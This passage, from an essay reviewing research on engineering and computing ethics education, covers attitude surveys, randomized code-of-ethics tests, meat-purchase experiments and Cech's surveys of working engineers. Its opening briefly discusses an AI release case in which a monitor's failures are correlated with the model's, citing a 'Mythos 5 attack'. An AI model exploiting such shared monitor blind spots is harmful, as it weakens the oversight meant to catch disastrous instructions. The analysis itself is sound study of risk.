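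But the failures may not be independent. Suppose that whatever leads the system to give a disastrous instruction also makes the monitor fail half the time. The chance that both fail becomes 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, and the expected deaths rise to 5,000. This worry is realistic because, in the Mythos 5 attack, one type of monitor would have made the same mistake as the model.

The engineer should probably begin with hazard analysis, because most of the other approaches use the 1 in 10,000 figure without checking it. An engineer who has found the shared failure has a good reason to withhold approval under any of the theories, and something specific to report under the code. However, hazard analysis doesn't determine who may impose the remaining risk, or on whom.

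### Individual choice and rule-following

That example is itself flawed because it makes the safety of 200 million people depend on one engineer. Several critics think ethics courses do this too often. In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argue that AI ethics teaching encourages a myth of technologists as "ethical unicorns" who can handle everything themselves, and that it undervalues what the humanities and social sciences could contribute. In *Computer Science Ethics Education in Australia*, Gorur, Hoon and Kowal (2020) made a related complaint after finding a strong emphasis on individual professional conduct.

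Engineering educators call the study of individual decisions micro-ethics and the study of a profession's effects on society macro-ethics. The Kansas State course is an example of micro-ethics. According to its description in the National Academies' 2016 collection, it focuses on the engineer as an individual designer, consultant, inspector, contractor, vendor or government employee.

Considering each engineer's responsibility separately can miss catastrophic risk that builds up across many systems. Suppose companies release 500 systems, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. Every engineer can truthfully say that the risk from their own system is small, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. No single release decision creates that combined risk, and only an industry agreement or a regulator could control it.

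A second criticism, from Ferdman and Ratti, is that teaching ethics through codes can make ethics seem like an external legal requirement, which encourages people to look for loopholes. Rules also can't anticipate every situation. In the release case, an engineer could satisfy a duty to report by sending a memo that nobody is likely to read.

Both criticisms have reasonable replies. Ferdman and Ratti would keep codes in the classroom as a record of what a professional community has agreed to value. And whatever the regulator does, someone still has to decide whether to approve the release. Most of Kansas State's students were already practising engineers, and decisions like this may be part of their job.

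Courses may also be less individualistic than the critics suggest. Hess and colleagues found that 15 of the 24 exemplary programmes taught social or ethical issues together with technical material, and that many aimed to help students notice engineering's effects on society. However, the academy asked applicants to connect ethics with technical content, which weakens this evidence.

The criticism about expertise has better support. Only 23 of the 100 computing papers mentioned involving an expert from outside computing, and 14 of those used guest speakers. A guest lecture gives a philosopher or sociologist little influence over the rest of the course.

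Brown and colleagues consider both levels necessary but think it impractical to expect one instructor or course to cover both. Ferdman and Ratti make a more practical suggestion, to separate the moral questions in a module from the political ones. In the release case, whether to hide a failed test is a moral question for the engineer, while how much risk a country should accept from automated utilities is a political question that students would need political philosophy as well as ethics to discuss.

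Instructors can't make all of these changes alone. *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education* (Martin, Conlon and Bowe, 2021) groups the difficulties reported in the field into four levels: individual teaching, the institution, accreditation policy and the culture of engineering. A lecturer can quickly rewrite a case study, but adding a political philosopher to the course requires money and the department's support.

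### Students who set the theories aside

Students who learn ethical theories may not use them. In *How Do Computer Science Students Make Decisions in Ethical Situations?*, Hedayati-Mehdiabadi (2022) studied students in a professional ethics course that taught consequence-based, duty-based and virtue ethics, and found that few of them used these theories. The study used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what participants say instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

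This result is discouraging for theory-first teaching, but it comes from one course. A student can compare harms and benefits sensibly without using the word "utilitarian", and the result doesn't show whether the same students would have reasoned worse without the lessons. It does suggest that instructors shouldn't treat a good exam answer about Kant as evidence that a student will think about consent when a manager wants something approved.

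The result fits Ferdman and Ratti's view that ethical judgement takes practice. Their modest goal for short modules is to teach students to see a technical object from a moral and political perspective as well as a technical one. In their example, students working on self-driving cars consider whether the training data makes the system worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, a task they could do well without being able to define deontology.

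Hedayati-Mehdiabadi recommends teaching critical thinking alongside the theories and helping students become more comfortable with ambiguity. According to Brown and colleagues, Hedayati-Mehdiabadi also advises instructors to discuss how people use ethical frameworks "as an excuse to justify one's stance". This could easily happen in the release case. An engineer who already wants to approve the system needs only a benefit estimate above 100 lives to justify doing so, and the company that stands to profit can probably supply one.

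## Tests of whether courses change students

Researchers have tested whether ethics teaching changes students' attitudes, reasoning, intentions and behaviour. If a company asks a new graduate to work on a dangerous project, thinking the project is wrong is an attitude, explaining why takes reasoning, saying "I would refuse" expresses an intention, and turning the project down is behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested attitudes, which are the easiest to measure. They have fairly good evidence that a few class sessions can change what students say about ethics and about their own abilities. Their best evidence that teaching changes behaviour comes from students' lunch purchases.

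### Attitudes and confidence

The computer scientist Diane Horton and her colleagues have published three studies of the University of Toronto's embedded modules. The first, from 2022, compared 217 students in a programming course that included two modules to 624 students in a different course at the same level that had none. The modules were about COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, and each student had to argue for an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or someone who cared most about privacy.

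At the start and end of the study, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and how well they thought they could handle them (self-efficacy). According to *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, the average score for students with modules rose from 28.1 to 32.4 out of a possible 42, while the average for the others rose from 27.9 to 28.2.

To judge whether a gap of 4.2 points is large, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The standard deviation here was about 6.8 points, which gives an effect size of about 0.6, a substantial result for two modules. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with modules scored higher than about 73% of the comparison group.

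But Horton and colleagues did not assign students to the courses at random. The course with modules was for computer science majors, and 24% of its participants were women, compared with 38% in the other course. The difference in results may therefore be a selection effect, meaning it comes from who took each course rather than from the teaching. The equal starting scores make that less likely, but majors may still respond more readily to the same lesson. Students who feel more able to raise a concern may also still say nothing when a manager wants the project finished.

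The second study, from 2023, looked at students who had taken modules in several courses. According to its abstract, on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, more modules were "not necessarily better". A modest number, spread over the degree, may be enough to keep attitudes and self-efficacy high. This casts some doubt on the Harvard team's expectation that repetition would achieve what no single session could. It doesn't refute that expectation, because the team wanted ethical thinking to become a habit, and students' skill could keep improving after their confidence had levelled off.

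For the third study, in 2024, Horton and colleagues followed students into industry and research placements. They asked whether the modules had led students to learn more about ethics on their own, and whether students recognised and handled ethical problems better at work. Horton told the University of Toronto that the results suggested both, even after modules in only one or two courses. The researchers called for further assessment.

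The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page quotes some students on their internships. One paid for accessibility features that nobody had asked for. Another, a data engineer, recognised that some personal data might have been collected unethically and handled it more carefully. These actions, one of which cost the student money, are more impressive than a higher score on a questionnaire. But the programme chose which comments to publish, and both interns improved a project they had accepted. An intern who declined a task would be better evidence of whether students will refuse work they object to.

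*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, a Northeastern University study, had no comparison group. It surveyed the same students before and after modules that lasted at most two class sessions in autumn 2021. Students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements about technology design and a fifth about their choice of major, which no ethics lesson should affect.

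| Statement (paraphrased) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to work with experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

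The answers to the last statement should not have changed. Agreement with it rose as much as agreement that designers should consider moral implications, so only the changes on the first and third statements are convincing. The third matters more for whether engineers refuse work, because an engineer who thinks the law determines what is right has no moral reason to turn down a legal project. But half the students had already rejected that idea as strongly as the scale allowed, so the module had little left to teach them about it.

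Students also tended to agree that the module had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers, with an average rating of 4.03. To check whether they were just being polite, the researchers asked whether the module had improved their programming. The average was only 2.58, and the researchers concluded that politeness was not a concern. This check is weak, since a student who wanted to please the instructor could praise an ethics lesson without saying it had taught them to code. The results also come from only 189 of the 416 enrolled students, after the researchers excluded incomplete, rushed and mismatched surveys.

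Neither university's scale shows in detail what students remember. For *Responsible Computing* (2022), McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues interviewed first-year computer science students eight months after a course on the social effects of data collection, bias and tracking. One group had also held regular discussions led by fellow students. The students were alert to the risks people face because of race, gender and, to some extent, age, but they struggled to work out who was responsible for those risks and what to do about them. Over the longer term, they tended to recall and apply the ethical issues closest to their own identities.

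Confusion about responsibility is the bigger obstacle to refusal, because someone who can't say who is responsible for a harm is unlikely to hold themselves responsible. But researchers are still measuring confidence. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) examined students' self-efficacy in three courses and asked the students whether they thought ethics belonged in the curriculum.

### Learning how to object

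A student who knows a project is dangerous may still not know whom to tell. In *A graduate-level course module to introduce electrical engineering master's students*, Davis, Finelli and Cech (2022) described a two-session University of Michigan module on engineers' duty to the public. They asked students to describe an incident in which more training would have helped. Several had not known whether or how to act. One had heard coworkers discuss something unethical but did not tell a manager, assuming it would get sorted out, and it became a serious problem for the company.

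For the final assignment, students wrote a short public statement about a concern in their field, naming who should be notified and who should act. AI was the most common subject, especially self-driving vehicles, followed by military uses of new technology. Some students wanted companies or governments to act. One argued that engineers should refuse to work for companies that profit from killing, and so "starve these companies of the talent they need", though the student was writing for a grade and had no such job to turn down.

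Two of the same researchers then developed a longer course that met two hours a week for seven weeks. *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) reports on its autumn 2024 pilot with 11 master's students and five undergraduates. Of the courses tested here, this one comes closest to preparing students to object.

The first module, in weeks one and two, covered engineers' duties. Students compared the IEEE code with the ethics statements of companies such as Google, Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and looked for what the companies had left out. They also discussed ethical concerns from their own internships, jobs and laboratories.

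The second module covered institutional obstacles, such as workplace training that focuses on avoiding lawsuits, and start-ups whose structure makes it hard to consider the public early on. It also covered obstacles from engineering culture, which often treats social questions as a distraction from real technical work. Students added others and discussed how engineers could overcome them.

The third module taught students to intervene. In week five, they analyzed published opinion pieces, then drafted their own, with evidence, an opposing argument and a proposed solution. Week six covered whistleblowing. Students read real cases and discussed reporting channels, from a supervisor or a company hotline to a government regulator, along with the personal risks and legal protections. Groups then planned how they would report several examples of wrongdoing. In the last week, pairs of students presented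 a concern as if to legislators, chief executives or another audience with the power to act.

The one clear change between the surveys before and after the course was that students worried more about how technology affects Americans' privacy and security. They also agreed more strongly that they wanted a career that helps people, but a class of 16 is too small to test most such differences reliably.

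The only evidence that students learned how to intervene is their anonymous comments. "Now I know how to 'be' a whistleblower," one wrote. Another said they had already known about the responsibilities but might not have acted on them. These comments are encouraging, but a better test would require students to work out, for an unfamiliar case, whom they could tell, in what order, and which laws would protect them.

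Cech and Finelli suspect that students who chose the course already cared more than most, so the changes might be larger if it were compulsory. The changes could just as easily be smaller, because volunteers are usually more willing to learn. Even a good result on a harder test would show only that students knew how to report a danger. A student who learns exactly how much legal protection whistleblowers have may decide to keep quiet. The strategies Cech and Finelli describe also do not include declining the work.

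### Reasoning

Better moral reasoning might help an engineer recognise a bad argument for going ahead with a project. The most common test of moral reasoning is the Defining Issues Test, which sorts people's judgements about moral dilemmas into stages. People score higher if they appeal to general principles and, in one version of the test, if they avoid arguments from self-interest.

STEMEdhub describes a study that used this test to compare a full-term ethics course with ethics modules in an engineering course. The full course had an effect size below 0.2. An effect of 0.2 would put the average student ahead of about 58% of students with no ethics teaching, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The modules had a slightly negative effect. Neither group improved significantly more than a class with no ethics teaching.

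Toronto's effect on interest and confidence was at least three times as large as the full course's effect on reasoning. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tests on different students, but teaching may plausibly raise confidence more easily than skill. That could be a disadvantage if it left students surer of poor judgements.

Meta-analyses, which combine the effect sizes of many studies, give more encouraging results. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) cites some that found teaching focused on reasoning can change moral judgements, though it is unclear which part of the teaching does so. But a 2017 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences did not examine behaviour, because almost every study had measured reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of the rules. It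 therefore could not show whether the teaching led anyone to act differently, for example by refusing to do something. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) gives this gap as a reason for its own experiment.

A newer study used essays instead of a standard test. For *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (2025), Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari added ethics to the lectures, homework and final project of a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. In one assignment, students used people's voices and physiological signals during a job interview to predict whether those people were employable, then discussed what would happen if a company used such a system.

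The students' answers to a 28-item questionnaire about AI ethics did not change significantly. Among the 33 students who completed both surveys, the average depth of their essays on cases such as medical diagnosis and hiring rose slightly, from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3. The study had no comparison group, and the students had seen the same essay questions at the start of term, so some of the gain may have come from having more time to think about them.

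Still, the difference between the two results shows that students can learn to explain a problem more fully without changing their general opinions. A study that used only the questionnaire would have missed this. An engineer who can explain exactly why a hiring system is unfair has a better chance of persuading a manager to fix it, but might still build it if the manager said no.

### What people say they would do

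Foster-Hanson and colleagues came closer to answering that question by asking students how they would make decisions as developers. They compared 67 students who had taken a technology ethics course at an American research university with 315 who had not. Each student read four scenarios about developing a product, such as facial recognition software. Only the last two described an ethical problem.

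On a scale from 1 to 7, the ethics students said they would give society's goals more weight than the comparison group did (5.72 against 5.36) and their organisation's goals less (4.74 against 5.13). They were also more likely to say they would consult experts and people with different perspectives. These are the right intentions for someone who might have to object to a project. But the researchers did not find the clear advantage they had hoped for in the scenarios that left the ethical problem unstated, as it would be at work.

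The students had chosen the ethics course, and only about half of the 132 enrolled took part in this comparison. The researchers had planned to compare students before and after the course, but only 33 of the ethics students completed both surveys. So the course may have changed students' priorities, or it may have attracted students who already had those priorities. The researchers say they can't draw conclusions about causes, and they ask whether students would keep to their stated priorities as "employees with bills to pay".

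The ethics students were also more pessimistic about the industry. They agreed more than the comparison group that developers normally put their own careers first. This belief could lead graduates to avoid employers where developers behave this way, or it could make going along with a bad project seem normal.

This course also covered long-term threats from AI and cases in which whistleblowers struggled to raise the alarm or never came forward. It was a good opportunity to test how students respond to catastrophic risk, but the published results concern ordinary product decisions. The other new studies did not test this either. The Colorado essays were about cases such as diagnosis and hiring, and the Michigan students' presentations covered topics such as deepfakes and medical privacy.

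The older studies also didn't measure students' views on catastrophic risk. Northeastern's AI students could analyse autonomous weapons for homework, including the worst that might happen if they came into wide use, but the survey had no question about this. Toronto's programme includes AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*, but the programme's six-question scale covers only ethical issues in technology generally. Even a large rise or fall in a student's concern about losing control of AI would not show up in any of these surveys.

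Students who choose an ethics course may already differ from those who don't, a problem that random assignment addresses. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a randomized test of whether a professional code affects decisions. In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

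The students and professionals then responded to 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to either group's answers in any scenario. This is discouraging for instructors who expect handing out a code to guide decisions.

The experiment does not prove that codes are useless. The comparison group had also just read a reminder about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that reminder. The groups were also small. In the scenario on the responsibility to report, both students and professionals who saw the code were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the more popular answer, a difference that could be real or due to chance. A larger study might have settled which. Reading a code for a few minutes is also very different from taking a course in which students argue about how to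 apply it.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 12 of the 63 students (19%) and 42 of the 105 professional developers (40%) said they would write such software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal said they would.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases may influence people more than codes do. This is plausible and supports the many instructors who teach with cases. But the study did not assign those 19 students to learn about the Volkswagen case. They may have followed the news because they already cared about such issues, or they may have recognised the right answer.

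Even a convincing result from such a test would show only what people say when refusing has no consequences for them. At Volkswagen, software engineers objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities, and the company kept selling the cars.

### What students did

Until recently, the few studies of behaviour were not encouraging either. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but four studies were too few for a firm conclusion.

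Eric Schwitzgebel then joined fellow philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer to run a larger test on eating meat, which Singer is famous for arguing against. Singer and Cokelet predicted that students who studied the subject would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

In 2017, researchers divided 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The other did the same with an article arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Students in both groups could also watch a video. When students signed up for a discussion section, they did not know which topic they would get. Assignment was close to random for most students in the spring, but less so in the autumn.

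The researchers then obtained dining-card receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% after it in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because students did not know that anyone was studying their receipts. But everyone who taught the meat sessions was a vegetarian, so students may have responded to the teacher as much as to the argument. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. About 90% of the students who used one bought a meal with meat, in both groups. But only a third of the students used a voucher, so this part of the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

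The main result held up when the same researchers repeated the experiment in 2019, with some teaching assistants who ate meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, report that meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among 113 students with receipts, but did not fall among 226 students who had not taken the classes. They also describe an independent experiment in economics classes that taught the climate and health effects of meat. Meat purchases there fell from about 58% to 54%, but returned to roughly earlier levels by the end of the academic year.

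So an ordinary class can change what students do, at least for a few weeks. That matters because it was reasonable to doubt it. But there are several reasons to think refusing a project would be harder to teach.

The most obvious is how much a person has to give up. A student who skips the burger can buy something else at the same counter, while an engineer who turns down a project may lose a promotion or a job. The charity sessions, which asked students to give up luxuries, hint at how students respond when asked for a larger sacrifice. Afterwards, those students were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than the students who had discussed meat. The gap between the groups was modest and concerned intentions, not actual spending. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have reacted against the challenge, or may have realised how much they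 would have to give up. A class that told students to turn down well-paid jobs could provoke either reaction.

Students could also compromise by buying somewhat less meat. Many did, and in the 2017 receipts only one student clearly seems to have become a vegetarian. An engineer has less room to compromise over a job offer, because they can't accept part of a position. Once in the job, they can make small compromises, such as declining one task, but each may require a difficult conversation with a manager.

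Students' opinions were also only weakly linked to their purchases. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Squaring it shows that opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Even students' stated plans to choose other food accounted for less than 5%. Since plans predicted food purchases so poorly, an engineering student's stated priorities probably don't predict well what they will do years later with a family and a mortgage.

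In the second experiment, students could anonymously promise to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who promised ranged from none in some discussion groups to 81% in another, according to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, and teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason. That pressure can favour the ethical choice in class, but an engineer's colleagues have usually agreed to do the project, so pressure at work will tend to favour going ahead.

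The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they could treat a fall in purchases as a success. There is no such agreement about working for a company that builds advanced AI, and a good course might lead one student to refuse and another to join its safety team. Counting refusals as successes would make sense only for a project that nearly everyone considers wrong, such as software that cheats a safety test. Researchers could randomly assign students to a class on refusal or on another subject, and later offer them all paid work on a fictional version of such a project. They could then record who turned it down and how much pay they gave up.

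## Surveys of engineers after graduation

Surveys of working engineers come closer to measuring behaviour than most classroom tests do, because these engineers have had real managers and real chances to object. Erin Cech, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, led the best-known surveys. She found that students' concern for the public fell during their engineering degrees and did not recover at work. She later found that engineers who remembered ethics training from their engineering classes were more likely to have acted on a concern. These findings seem to conflict but can both be true, and neither establishes that training changes what engineers do.

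### Falling concern during the degree

Cech followed students who started engineering degrees in 2003 at four colleges in the north-eastern United States: MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College (a women's college) and Olin College, which teaches only engineering. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) reports on 245 students who stayed in engineering. Cech asked them how important three things were to a successful career, and how important four aims were to them personally: improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

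| Measure | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career: professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Career: understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Career: understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Three career questions combined | 4.35 | 3.89 | −0.46 |
| Four personal aims combined | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

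Students answered the career questions on a scale from 1 to 5 in their first and third years, and the personal questions on a scale from 1 to 4 in their first and fourth. The combined career rating fell by about 12% of its scale's range, and the personal rating by 6%. Of the three career questions, the one that mentions ethics had the smallest decline, and the one about how people use machines accounted for more than half of the combined decline.

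A student can give a lower career rating without caring less. The question was about what makes a career successful, and a third-year student who has done an internship may have learned that employers seldom promote people for thinking about the consequences of technology. The personal questions measure concern better, and they show a smaller fall.

Cech's later article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), covers 326 students from the same four colleges, 55% of them at MIT. The students answered surveys each spring and again 18 months after graduation, according to a Rice University press release, *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013). Cech told the National Society of Professional Engineers (*Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014) that scores on all four of her measures, the three career questions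 and the personal scale, fell significantly. They did not rebound after graduation.

The last survey covered graduates who had taken engineering jobs. Cech had suggested in 2010 that some of the most concerned students might leave the profession. If they had, average concern among the rest could have stayed low even if some of them had regained theirs. Students who graduated on time would also have answered in late 2008, during a financial crisis, when many new engineers probably had more immediate worries.

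The 2010 analysis included nobody from other subjects, so it can't show whether history or biology students lost some of their idealism too. Cech acknowledged in the interview that, with a sample of this size, her study "can't be the final word".

### How much the programme is to blame

Cech thinks engineering education causes much of the decline. In the NSPE interview, she described three beliefs that students absorb: that social and political questions don't belong in technical work, that technical skills are worth more than social ones, and that people succeed or fail on their own merits. Students who hold the third belief may blame the poor for their poverty and so think it isn't engineers' concern.

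To test this, she asked students how important ethical and social issues, the policy implications of engineering and a broad education were to their programme. On a scale from 1 to 4, these three together averaged 2.94 in the first year and 2.82 in the third, while foundations in mathematics and science averaged more than 3.7. Students who saw more emphasis on the three in their first year were more concerned about public welfare later, and their concern fell less.

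Cech calls this relationship causal, which is too strong. Her models hold the college constant, so they mostly compare students who attended the same college and may have taken many of the same classes. Much of the difference between those students must be in how they perceived the programme. A student who already cares about ethics may notice it more in lectures and still care about it two years later, whatever the programme does.

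The averages also fit the explanation poorly. Students' ratings of the emphasis on ethical and social issues rose slightly, from 2.81 to 2.95, while their own concern fell. The models for the two combined scales, which also include gender and college, explain only about 4% and 6% of the variation in how much students changed.

One result seems to point the other way. Students who thought their programme's emphasis had declined ended up with higher social consciousness, Cech's name for the four personal aims combined. She interprets this as possible resistance by students who noticed what was missing. A simpler possibility is that students who rated the emphasis highly at the start had the most room to lower their rating, and tended to be more concerned later anyway.

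Slides that Cech presented on the 2014 article, also titled *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, show that in the larger sample the perceived emphasis on ethical and social issues predicted all four measures. Students who rated that emphasis one point higher later gave ratings roughly a quarter to a third of a point higher on those measures. The association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether students' ratings of emphasis reflect what a programme teaches or what a student notices.

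More than a decade later, *Defining a Successful Engineering Career* (Frye and Streiner, 2026) put Cech's three career questions to first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China. The survey received 1,675 usable responses from 2021 to 2024, 62% of them from the University of Pittsburgh. Students who recalled ethics modules in other classes gave higher ratings on all three questions, and their odds of giving a higher rating to professional and ethical responsibilities were 76% greater. Students who had taken a general ethics or philosophy course did not differ detectably from those who hadn't.

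Frye and Streiner conclude that modules are the most effective form of ethics teaching. Their data can't establish this, because they surveyed each student only once and relied on what students remembered. They themselves recommend a before-and-after study. A dedicated ethics course for technical professions was also associated with higher ratings on all three questions, though the difference was clear on only one. The apparent advantage of modules over such courses may therefore be small.

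The students' country mattered more than any kind of ethics teaching. Americans gave the highest ratings and Dutch students the lowest. The study can't show whether modules prevent the decline that Cech found, because all the students were in their first year.

### What working engineers remember and do

Cech's later research is on working engineers. In the 2022 pilot, Cech and Finelli recruited 120 of them through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, the engineers had finished their highest degree about nine years earlier. About 32% recalled undergraduate teaching on ethical responsibilities, 29% on the societal consequences of engineering design and 19% on responsibilities to public welfare.

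Each engineer imagined working on a phone camera and finding out that the boss was falsifying data. The researchers randomly varied what the boss was hiding: toxic materials, poor performance on some skin tones, failure to comply with disability law, or sexual harassment in the division. Engineers then rated how much they agreed with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers ran a regression for each statement and each kind of training. Each regression estimated the difference in agreement between engineers with and without the training, holding constant their degree, years since graduating, gender, race, whether they were born abroad, and which scenario they had read. A negative number means that trained engineers agreed less.

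| Statement | Trained in ethical responsibilities | Trained in public welfare | Trained in societal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00* | −0.86* | −0.76* |
| This happens all the time in organisations | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55* |
| Reporting it would be outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| My colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

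*Statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Engineers who remembered training were much less likely to dismiss the falsified data as irrelevant to their work (first row). The evidence on reporting is much weaker, since none of the six gaps in the last two rows met the usual standard for statistical significance. Cech and Finelli still list greater comfort with reporting among their findings because they also counted results that met a looser 10% standard.

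The researchers treat agreement that problems such as falsified data happen "all the time" as a way of playing them down. But engineers who agree might also be right. The researchers cite a study in which nearly three-quarters of the engineers interviewed had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma at work. An engineer could also believe that falsified data is common and be more determined to report it for that reason.

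The researchers randomly assigned the scenarios, and the kind of wrongdoing affected how willing engineers were to speak up. Engineers who read about disability law or harassment were less comfortable with reporting, and more worried about losing colleagues' respect, than those who read about toxic materials. The researchers did not randomly assign training, so the experiment does not show whether training affects willingness to speak up.

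Cech and Finelli then surveyed a representative sample of more than 500 US engineers and published the results in 2024 in *Learning to prioritize the public good*. Engineers who recalled public welfare training in their engineering classes were more likely to recognise their duty to protect public health and safety and to see ethical responsibilities as important in their own jobs. They were also more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on an issue that concerned them.

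The University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024) reports that only about a third of the engineers had received such training in their undergraduate engineering programmes. Nearly a third had never received it from any source, which leaves roughly another third who had received it only elsewhere, such as at work or in a professional society. In interviews, many current master's students said they felt unprepared.

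In The Conversation article *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Cech and a doctoral student reported that engineers with formal training were 30% more likely than those without it to have noticed an ethical problem at work and 52% more likely to have acted.

These are relative figures, so the gaps in percentage points may be modest. A little over a quarter of the engineers had encountered a concerning situation. If the exact share was 26%, and a third of the engineers had the training, a 30% relative difference would mean about 31% of trained engineers had noticed something, compared with 24% of the others.

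The 52% is harder to interpret because it may cover all engineers or only those who had noticed a problem. If it covers all engineers, some of the difference in action comes from noticing, since an engineer has to notice a problem before acting on it. Dividing 1.52 by 1.30 gives 1.17, which would mean that among engineers who had noticed a problem, those with training were only about 17% more likely to act. Training would then be more useful for recognising a dangerous project than for objecting to it. If the 52% covers only engineers who had noticed a problem, the difference in willingness to act is much larger. "Taken action" could also mean anything from raising a worry in a meeting to resigning.

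In the national survey, 17% of engineers had encountered an ethical concern that made them consider leaving their job. In an earlier survey that Cech and Finelli cite, 7% of engineers said an ethical dilemma was the main reason they had left a previous job. Neither figure measures whether training made engineers more likely to leave.

### How much selection could explain

Engineers who already cared about ethics may have chosen more ethics classes, paid more attention in them and remembered them longer. They may also be more likely to act. This selection effect could produce a difference like the one Cech and Finelli found even if the training had no effect.

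Suppose 500 of 1,000 engineers are concerned about ethics. Of these, 70% recall training and 30% have acted on a problem. Among the other 500, 40% recall training and 15% have acted. Within each group, engineers who recall training are as likely to have acted as those who don't, so training has no effect.

| | Recall training | Don't recall training |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned engineers | 350, of whom 105 acted | 150, of whom 45 acted |
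| Other engineers | 200, of whom 30 acted | 300, of whom 45 acted |
| Total | 550, of whom 135 acted (24.5%) | 450, of whom 90 acted (20%) |

A survey of these engineers would find that those who recalled training were about 23% more likely to have acted. This is entirely because a larger share of them were concerned.

Reaching 52% requires stronger assumptions. With the same recall rates, concerned engineers would have to act about five times as often as the others, for example 30% compared with 6%. Alternatively, with the original action rates, 85% of concerned engineers and 25% of the others would have to recall training. Selection that strong is possible but seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

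Differences in memory could make the link between ethics training and speaking up look stronger than it is. An engineer who once reported a manager may remember an ethics lecture that a classmate has forgotten. Respondents also described their own actions, and people who like to think of themselves as ethical may overstate both their training and their willingness to speak up.

Researchers need to know how concerned each engineer was before the class. Asking only about current concern isn't enough. If training raises concern, and concern leads to action, comparing engineers who are equally concerned now would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

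Cech reported that training in formal engineering courses was the only kind with a "robust connection" to how engineers understood their responsibilities. Training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college had comparatively little connection. This contrast is the best reason to think that training has some effect. If concerned people simply remembered more training, one would expect a link for the other kinds too, especially for training in professional societies, which engineers choose to join. However, Cech notes that many engineers don't belong to a society or choose not to train there, and a real difference can be hard to detect in a small group.

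She has a plausible explanation for the pattern. Engineering students learn early that technical classes count most, so when they discuss public welfare in one, they conclude that it will matter in their work. But employers have reasons not to teach their engineers to question what the company is building. If she is right, a lecture on misalignment might do more good in a machine learning course than in a company's annual compliance training.

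### Alumni of a single course

Researchers can use enrolment records to identify who took a course, rather than relying on memory. *Engineering ethics and the public* (Mazzola, Roy and Edwards, 2023) reports a survey of former students of an elective graduate course that Virginia Tech had taught since 2010. Students in the course studied high-profile cases of misconduct and interviewed members of the public, often people who saw themselves as victims of wrongdoing by engineers or scientists.

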